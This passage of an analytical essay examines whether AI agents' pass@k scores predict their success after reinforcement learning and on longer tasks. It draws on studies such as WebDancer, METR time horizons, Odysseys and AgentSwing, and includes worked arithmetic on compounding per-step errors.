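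Cover@τ also has drawbacks. It excludes a sound but difficult solution that works one time in fifty along with the guesses, and it counts a wrong method that happens to give the right answer every time. It is also very imprecise with only three attempts per task. Dragoi and colleagues mention another remedy, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. A web agent's evaluator could similarly check whether the agent had opened a page that supports its answer. This would separate most guesses from real solutions, even on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds.

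### How reinforcement learning uses rare successes

The claim that training can make occasional successes more frequent has a clear mechanism behind it. Reinforcement learning favors the choices made in attempts that did better than others at the same task. GRPO and similar methods calculate each attempt's relative score as follows:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores +2.65, so training reinforces rarer successes more strongly.

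If all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent learns nothing from it. An agent with a 30 percent success rate has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with 8 percent for an agent with a 1 percent success rate. The best reason to expect pass@k to be informative about training is that pass@8 is the share of tasks on which a group of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from.

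### Training results for web agents

The WebDancer results at least partly support the idea that occasional success can be trained into reliable success. Wu and colleagues trained the agent first to imitate successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning. For versions built on ordinary language models, pass@1 on GAIA after reinforcement learning was comparable to pass@3 before it.

But pass@3 also rose substantially, so the earlier pass@3 was not a ceiling. For the version built on QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, reinforcement learning improved both measures only marginally. Wu and colleagues suggest that very long attempts make rewards too sparse. WebDancer's best published scores on GAIA are 51.5 percent for pass@1 and 64.1 percent for pass@3, so a sizable gap remained after training.

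The starting point also mattered. When the team skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to QwQ-32B, its pass@3 on GAIA was only 5 percent. The same model had scored 37.8 percent in one attempt with a standard prompt and no training. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but a respectable success rate before training did not guarantee a good result afterward.

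*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a later agent from the same company, Alibaba. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's scores on all four tests, and pass@1 rose by a much larger proportion than pass@3. The paper concludes that training lets the agent come "near its full potential with just a single sample", which treats pass@3 as the measure of full potential.

A larger proportional rise in pass@1 than in pass@3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for pass@k tends to produce one. If an agent's success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent on every task, its pass@1 rises by 100 percent and its pass@3 by 80 percent, from 27 to 49. The ratio of pass@3 to pass@1 falls, but the gap between them widens from 17 to 29 percentage points. WebSailor's results show that successes became more frequent, but not that the agent was approaching a limit set by its earlier pass@3.

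*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller gains from training a 30-billion-parameter search agent on live websites. The table shows the agent's scores before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and how much of the original gap between pass@1 and pass@3 was closed by the increase in pass@1.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@3 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@3 after | Share of gap closed |
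|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 45.0% | 60.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 17% |
| BrowseComp | 10.8% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 18.9% | 19% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 23.8% | 38.1% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 13% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 43.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 65.0% | 8% |

If pass@3 predicted the trained agent's pass@1, the last column would be close to 100 percent. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used only 1,000 training questions, and more training might have closed more of the gap. But pass@3 does not indicate how much training that would take, which is itself a problem for using it as a forecast.

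They mainly proposed giving partial credit to failed attempts. In one example, the agent must find who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director would normally get no reward, just like an agent that found nothing. With partial credit, it gets part of the reward for the names it found. A smaller agent's pass@3 on BrowseComp rose from 10.5 to 16.1 percent with partial credit, and only to 11.7 percent without it. Partial credit also lets the agent learn from a task on which every attempt fails, so training no longer depends entirely on the tasks that pass@k counts.

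### Sharpening what a model can already do

Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on mathematics to explain why pass@1 caught up with the old pass@3. Their main source, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning at increasing values of k. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

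A model's capability boundary is the set of tasks it can solve at least once in very many attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already solve, the trained model's boundary lies within the original one, and the original model's pass@k at very large k is an upper limit on the trained model's pass@1. The trained model's pass@1 can still exceed the original model's pass@3, because the original model may need more than three attempts to solve some tasks.

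Lucky guesses make the mathematical evidence harder to interpret, since many of the answers are numbers. A model that varies its answers more will guess more of them correctly in a thousand attempts, and training tends to reduce variety. Chance may therefore explain some of the original models' recovery at large k.

Milletarì and Kundu found a sharpening pattern in an agent that carries out business tasks. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 tasks from the earlier sections. The average success rate rose from 52 to 61 percent, but pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. The trained agent succeeded more often on tasks it could already do but did not clearly learn to do new ones.

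Even here, the original pass@20 of 89 percent would have been a poor forecast of the trained pass@1 of 61 percent. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are probably due to chance, since each task had a limited number of attempts, but an operator should not assume that training improves every task the agent can sometimes do.

### Varying the attempts and the number of rounds

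Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that agents differ from models that solve mathematics problems in one go. An agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, it can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction per attempt.

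The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 questions in each of three categories. Mathematics problems involved no search tool, comparison questions needed two independent searches, and chained questions needed a second search based on the result of the first. One copy of the model then went through reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, and another learned to imitate expert solutions to the same 200. Each version made 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds on the search questions.

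| Questions | Solved by original model | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost | Solved after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Chained | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues take the increase from 77 to 81 chained questions as evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's boundary. The difference is very small, with five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. The mathematics results also suggest how much noise there is, because six questions switched between solved and unsolved there too, although training on search questions had no obvious bearing on them.

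Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a question is outside the original model's boundary. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row about 27 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift in probability toward strategies that the original model already had. By their definition, the questions were already inside the boundary if the original model sometimes succeeded with those strategies.

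The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the chained questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating agent never did, while the imitating agent solved only one that the other never did. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but each method had just one training run. Imitation also made the agent's searches more uniform. In 64 attempts per question, the imitating agent produced about 15 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The same model, trained on the same questions, ended up with a higher or lower pass@64 depending on the method.

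Single-attempt success (pass@1) matters most for the forecast, and reinforcement learning lowered it from 36.3 to 33.5 percent on the chained questions. With 6,400 attempts by each version, the drop is too large to be sampling error, though another training run might have gone differently. The original agent had a pass@64 of 77 percent, but training did not make its occasional successes more reliable.

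The experiment also provides little evidence about unstable websites. The agent searched only ten paragraphs per question, two of them useful, and repeating a query always returned the same paragraphs. The variation between attempts therefore came from the agent, and training should be best at reducing that kind of variation.

### Plausible steps and improbable runs

A larger set of experiments from November 2026 shows clearer gains at large k. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on tasks that take many turns, including revising programs, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid in the FrozenLake puzzle. All of these tasks can be reset. The trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts rose to 128, with three different training algorithms.

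The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows pass@8 for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, at a quarter of the usual turn limit and at the full limit.

| Task | Original, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Original, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Software tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
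| Databases | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With few turns, the trained agent was worse on all four. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed both versions of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent made the better choice in only 47 percent of the programming situations and 43 percent of those in FrozenLake. After a deliberately introduced mistake, however, it made the better choice about two thirds of the time. It also completed 38.5 percent of the programming tasks when starting from such a mistake, compared with 22.9 percent for the original model.

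Training mainly made the agent better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns. This helps less on tasks where a mistake, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, can't be undone.

The paper also offers an explanation of how an agent can gain so much when its individual actions hardly change. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that most of the trained agent's actions were about as probable under the original model as that model's own actions. But the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a complete attempt is under the trained model than under the original, reached about 228 for the trained agent's successes, compared with 26 for the original model's own successes.

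Training can raise pass@1 far above the earlier pass@3 because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the agent makes each one correctly with probability 0.8. It completes the task with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2 percent, so its pass@3 is 3.4 percent. If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.95, pass@1 becomes 36 percent, more than ten times the old pass@3. The agent could already make each of the 20 choices before training, but it completed the full sequence so rarely that a test with three attempts would almost certainly have missed it.

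The figure of 228 exaggerates the effect because it covers the exact wording of the agent's reasoning and actions. Two attempts can use different words and do the same thing, so the original model's chance of completing the task is much higher than its chance of reproducing one particular text.

This arithmetic also resolves much of the apparent conflict with Yue and colleagues. If the capability boundary includes every task with a success probability above zero, it includes nearly every task, and training can hardly expand it. If it includes only the tasks a model solves within 128 attempts, training can expand it by making long sequences of familiar steps more likely. The second definition is more useful in practice, but the boundary then depends on the number of attempts and the turn limit.

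### Whether pass@k forecasts the trained agent

Milletarì and Kundu write that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current agent and that it "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training". The evidence supports their claim about bounds. Pass@1 on the chained questions fell after training, so a high pass@k does not guarantee that training will improve pass@1.

A low pass@k does not rule out improvement either. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that language models with only their initial training on text typically have a pass@k of zero on agentic coding tasks, even at very large k, because they have not yet learned to use tools over many turns. Coding agents that succeed on such tasks are built by training these models further. For a more informative measurement, the paper starts a model that has not had this further training partway through a stronger agent's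 successful attempt, just before the decisive step, and counts how often it can finish.

It is less clear whether pass@k predicts anything. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at different stages of its initial training. Versions with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterward, so the measure can help a developer choose which version to train. But the experiments used mathematics problems rather than web tasks, and the versions with higher scores had also had more initial training. These results do not justify treating a model's pass@k as a prediction of its pass@1 after further training.

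Treating pass@k as a forecast of performance after training would also require a reason to prefer one value of k. The Alibaba agent AgentFounder scored 39.9 percent on BrowseComp in its main single-attempt test and 75.8 percent with 16 attempts, and intermediate values of k give forecasts between the two. The outcome also depends on the training method, so no single score measured before training can predict the result of every method. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B started with a pass@8 of 58.5 percent on FrozenLake and ended at 71.5, 78.0 or 85.0 percent, depending on which of three algorithms was used.

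Tongyi DeepResearch had already been through reinforcement learning when it reached a pass@3 of 60 percent, and its pass@1 was still 16 points lower, which is a further reason for caution. More training might narrow the gap. If the gap closed as little as it did for Zhao and colleagues' agent, pass@1 would rise from 43 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. If it closed as much as it did for some versions of WebDancer, pass@1 would reach about 60 percent.

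A better test of the forecast would give the same training to agents with the same pass@1 but different pass@k, then compare their pass@1 on new tasks. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra would suit this test because they have nearly the same pass@1 on Thinkingbox, but Kimi-K3 has a much higher pass@20. If pass@k measures potential for training, Kimi-K3's pass@1 should rise more. Developers could run the same comparison with less compute on several versions of one small model, and check the records for guesses before counting a success.

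## Whether success in k attempts carries over to longer tasks

Training that makes an agent reliable on today's tasks may not make it reliable on tasks ten times as long. Retrying may not solve this either, because an agent that starts over each time cannot combine a successful first half from one attempt with a successful second half from another.

The simplest model extends the earlier example of 20 correct choices in a row. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability q, independently, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the task with probability

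p = q^n

The table shows what this means for an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right. The last column gives the single-attempt success rate of an agent that gets 99.9 percent right.

| Steps | One attempt | Pass@3 | Attempts for an even chance of one success | One attempt at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 94% | 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 75% | 2 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 2% | about 105 | 61% |
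| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.01% | about 16,000 | 37% |

If an agent completes each step with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, its pass@3 is 94 percent on 50-step tasks but only 2 percent on 500-step tasks. The number of attempts it needs for an even chance of success doubles with every 69 additional steps. Reducing the error rate per step helps much more than adding attempts. On a 500-step task, this agent would need about 140 attempts to match what an agent with 99.9 percent success per step achieves in one.

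If a long job consists of k stretches of the same kind of work, and the agent gets each stretch right with probability p, it completes the job with probability p^k, which is the formula for pass^k. In this model, pass^k on short tasks predicts success on longer ones, and pass@k can rank agents in the wrong order. On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 had the higher pass@20 but GPT-6 Astra had the higher pass^20, so Astra would be the better choice for 20 similar requests in a row. Both agents would almost always fail a job that mixed 20 unrelated requests, because each has a pass@1 of just under 60 percent.

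### What the simple model leaves out

Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If the agent in the table repaired nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand would ruin an attempt, and its results would be those in the last column. The agents trained by Zhu and colleagues improved mainly by repairing more of their mistakes.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A 500-step task may consist of 499 routine clicks and one choice that the agent gets right half the time. The agent then completes the task about 50 percent of the time, and adding another 500 routine clicks would hardly change that rate. Counting steps overstates the difficulty of such a task.

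Failures can cluster too. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one attempt out of ten and then gets 10 percent of its steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but it completes 90 percent of its attempts at a 500-step task. If it instead misreads the same tenth of the tasks every time, its success rate is still 90 percent, but retrying doesn't help.

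### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer come from the research organization METR and mostly concern software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks and gave the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run.

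Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation for these results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

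T is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of it.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below adds the 80 percent horizon that the half-life model predicts.

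| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |

All three agents fall below 80 percent success much sooner than a constant failure rate would imply. The estimates are rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take on them. According to a May 2026 note in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had logged no new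 models between then and October, so the figures leave out the strongest agents of late 2026.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, κ (kappa):

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this model is the same as the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Estimates of κ for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which implies an 80 percent horizon of about 0.15 times the 50 percent one, much closer to the measured values. The estimate for people is about 0.37, so their success falls off even more slowly on very long tasks. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than this model.

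The estimated benefit of retrying depends heavily on the choice of curve. The next table compares the three curves for tasks longer than an agent's 50 percent horizon. The logistic curve is set to have the same 80 percent horizon as the curve with κ = 0.6.

| Curve | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | Attempts for an even chance at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
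| Half-life model | 25% | 0.1% | about 710 |
| κ = 0.6 | 35% | 6% | about 11 |
| Logistic | 38% | 16% | about 4 |

The last column assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard for the agent, which METR's results contradict. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If it did so here, GPT-5's pass@6 was about 67 percent and its pass^6 about 33 percent, so retrying would have left about a third of the tasks unsolved. These tasks are close in length to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had had an even chance on every one, the figures would have been about 98 and 2 percent.

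Such differences between tasks could also explain why the risk of failure seems to fall over time. Ord noted in his first paper that an average of several exponential curves declines more slowly than any single exponential. For example, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half would complete 58 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 1 percent for eight-hour tasks. The agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task, but nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes belong to the easier half. On an eight-hour task from the harder half, even a hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail.

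*Agent economics*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, uses the half-life model to argue that the cost of each success rises exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labor rises only in proportion to it. Cheaper computing would therefore barely extend the range of tasks worth giving to an agent. At ten times the 50 percent horizon, an operator would need 1,024 attempts on average, each perhaps ten times as expensive as an attempt at the horizon. With κ = 0.6, the average is 16 attempts. Longer tasks still make agents more expensive, but the limit on task length is much less sharp than the post suggests.

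METR's records offer some support for reading occasional success as a sign of potential. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed tasks of about an hour half the time. A year later, Opus 4.6 completed tasks of about 70 minutes 80 percent of the time. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But Opus 4.6 is a later model, so its results do not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's occasional successes were an early sign of the improvement.

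The horizons also do not apply directly to web agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work.

### The same agents on short and long tasks

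In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and ran each model three times on every task. The table shows pass@1 for four of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
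|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Success on short tasks did not reliably predict success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 percentage points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks but was 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5 on the longest.

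The decline was nevertheless far slower than a constant failure rate per minute would predict. The longest tasks take people at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so at a constant rate MiniMax M2.5 would have completed at most 22 percent of them, but it completed 83 percent. Human time seems to be a poor measure of length for some of this work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, and the average partial-credit score on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 as tasks got longer. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research and from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming.

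Khanal and colleagues conclude that success declines faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would imply. Their calculation treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, but even on those assumptions, eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than it predicts. They also attribute the decline to errors that lead to further errors. Such errors could make recovery harder, but when one error is enough to ruin an attempt, clustered errors leave more attempts error-free than independent errors would, as in the earlier example of the misread instructions.

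Another finding suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1 percent of its attempts on short tasks, but in 25 percent on the longest. Small errors accumulating over a long run cannot explain these early failures. Some of the other failures may be due to the limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per attempt, which matter more on long tasks.

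The results by task length include only pass@1, although three attempts per task are enough to calculate pass@3 and pass^3. Khanal and colleagues say they have released the records of all attempts, so other researchers could check whether pass@3 on the short tasks predicts success on the long ones better than pass@1 does.

A test with adjustable length avoids comparing entirely different tasks. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a grid of squares, some marked with letters. Each letter has a hidden effect, such as adding points only when the agent is near an edge, and the agent has to work out the rules by moving around. GLM-4.5 could choose when to stop exploring. The table shows its score, the percentage of rules it identified, and the average number of rules this implies.

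| Hidden rules | Score | Rules found per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

From two rules upward, the agent found the same number of rules however many there were, so its score fell only because there were more to find. Luo and colleagues instead take the falling score as evidence that agents struggle to sustain their reasoning. The lack of extra discoveries is still surprising, because if the agent had found each rule as easily as the single one, it would have identified 1.7 of the five on average. It may have stopped too early or lost track of its notes, or the additional letters may have made each effect harder to isolate. At most 5.6 percent of its attempts can have identified all five rules, so its 34 percent success rate with one rule is a poor guide to its success on the full task.

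### A longer attempt or another attempt

Some attempts fail because they end too soon. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 long tasks for the live web, many taken from people's real browsing histories. In one, the user wants a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York, with each surgeon's official profile open in its own tab. A model judge checks about six requirements per task, and a perfect completion meets all of them.

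With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 percent of the tasks perfectly. It scored 97.8 percent on the easy tasks, 71.7 percent on the medium ones and 11 percent on the hard ones, a drop that resembles the steep decline of the simple model. But when Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 steps, the overall figure rose to 76.5 percent, and the figure for a group of 76 hard tasks rose from about 10 percent to 64.5 percent. The step limit therefore caused much of the apparent decline with difficulty.

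One attempt of 200 steps did better than two independent attempts of 100 steps could have, though by a margin small enough for chance to have played some part. With a pass@1 of 44.5 percent, pass@2 is at most 69 percent, and it is that high only if all tasks are equally hard. Restarting seemed to help MolmoWeb on the much shorter WebVoyager tasks, but an agent that is making progress on a long task loses its work when it restarts. This is also why PASS@(k,T), the measure that Zhai and colleagues use, specifies the number of rounds as well as the number of attempts.

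More steps did not help every agent. The small model Qwen3.5-9B completed one of the 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and no others within 200, because it kept switching between tabs without making progress. Opus also failed some tasks despite the higher limit. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and never wrote the summary the user had asked for. Jang and colleagues estimate that Opus would still fail at least 14 percent of the tasks with unlimited steps. If an agent makes the same mistakes in every attempt, retrying will not help either, but the study does not report repeated attempts at the same task.

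*UltraHorizon* provides a counterexample from an older model, GLM-4.5, which scored 7.3 on the grid with 125 steps of exploration and 6.6 with 150. In a simulated genetics laboratory, it did best with only 25 experiments. The differences are small and each setting had 32 runs, so chance may explain some of them. Luo and colleagues got better results by clearing the agent's history when it grew too long and having the agent continue from its notes.

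### Diminishing returns on long tasks

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) shows what very large numbers of attempts can achieve on long tasks. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips or writing a formal mathematical proof. A program scored every submission, so choosing the best one did not require the imperfect selectors that web agents depend on.

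With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 50 independent agents achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the improvement that the best of 100 achieved over a single agent. This is roughly what ordinary random variation would produce. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

If scores are normally distributed, the best score rises slowly with the number of attempts, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. The best of 100 attempts is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and reaching 5 would take about two million attempts. Real scores do not always follow this distribution, but if a long task requires a result far above the agent's usual level, making more independent attempts is an inefficient way to get it.

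Working longer helped little on the one task for which Wang and colleagues give a detailed comparison. The average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Unlike Opus on the web tasks, these agents had apparently exhausted their useful approaches before the time limit.

Agents did much better when they shared partial results. On the formal proof, a single agent scored 3.5 out of 100 on average, and the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0. A team of ten agents that could post notes to one another averaged 23.2, and the best of ten such teams scored 54.8. Agents in a team can build on steps that others have completed instead of each having to find every step alone. Pass@k for a single agent measures only independent attempts, so it could underestimate what the same model achieves on long tasks as part of a team.

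### Reaching an answer and getting it right

Two agents with the same pass@k can respond very differently to longer tasks if they fail for different reasons. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, divide an agent's success rate into two factors:

pass@1 = η × ρ

Here η (eta) is the probability that the agent gives any final answer before it runs out of room or turns, and ρ (rho) is the probability that its answer is correct if it gives one.

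They applied this to ways of handling a full context, the text a model can take in at once. An agent can delete everything and start again from the question, summarize its work, or keep only the last few turns. AgentSwing tries all three in parallel for a few turns, and the model then chooses the most promising. The table shows Tongyi DeepResearch's results on 45 BrowseComp questions that were long enough to need such measures under every method.

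| When the context fills up | Reached an answer (η) | Answers correct (ρ) | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 24.4% | 81.8% | 20.0% |
| Summarize | 77.8% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Keep the last five turns | 93.3% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| AgentSwing | 75.6% | 41.2% | 31.1% |

The first three methods each answered nine questions correctly. When the agent restarted, it usually ran out of turns, but the few answers it gave were mostly right. It nearly always answered when it kept the last five turns, but was usually wrong. These numbers are small, and the questions it finished after restarting may have been easier.

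Retrying helps more when an agent fails by giving no answer than when it gives a wrong one. Suppose one agent reaches an answer in 25 percent of its attempts, and 80 percent of those answers are right. Another reaches an answer in 95 percent of its attempts, but only 21 percent of those are right. Both have a pass@1 of 20 percent and, if all questions are equally hard, a pass@4 of 59 percent. A user who makes up to four attempts and accepts the first answer would get a correct one 55 percent of the time from the first agent and 21 percent from the second. The first agent mainly needs more time to reach an answer, while the second needs someone to check its answers.

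Restarting within a single run is a kind of repeated attempt. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 48.0 percent with no special handling of its context, 58.0 percent with restarts and 60.5 percent with AgentSwing, using up to 400 turns. Each run submitted only one answer, yet the last two scores are close to the agent's pass@3 of 59.6 percent on the full benchmark. For these questions, pass@3 was therefore a reasonable estimate of what the agent could achieve by making better use of a longer run. But the tasks themselves were no longer than before, so the result does not show that the agent could handle longer tasks.

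Feng and colleagues also varied how much text the agent could accumulate before restarting and compared its answers on the questions it finished under every setting. The more text it had accumulated, the less often its answers were correct. If a longer task fills the context with more dead ends and irrelevant pages, both the chance of reaching an answer and the chance that the answer is right could fall.

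### What would support the inference

The most direct test would give the same agent tasks of several lengths, with many attempts at each, and report pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for every length. The step limit would have to rise with task length, or the test would have the same problem as the 100-step limit in *Odysseys*.

Tasks for testing this should differ in length but otherwise be as similar as possible. An evaluator could ask a web agent to find the enrollment count of one clinical trial, then of five trials, then of 20, and put the results in a table. If the agent had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each count, its pass@3 would fall from 99.9 percent for one trial to 32 percent for a correct table of 20. A much higher measured pass@3 on the 20-trial table would suggest that the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or that its errors cluster in a few attempts.

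To show whether pass@k has predictive value beyond pass@1, such a test would need several agents with the same pass@1 on short tasks. If pass@k indicates potential, the agents with a higher pass@k should do better on the long tasks. The simple model predicts the opposite for repetitive work, where agents with a higher pass^k should do better. Researchers could start with the raw data METR publishes from repeated runs on software tasks of many lengths. For the live web, they would need new measurements, which would ideally compare, at each task length, several short attempts with one long attempt that uses the same total number of steps.
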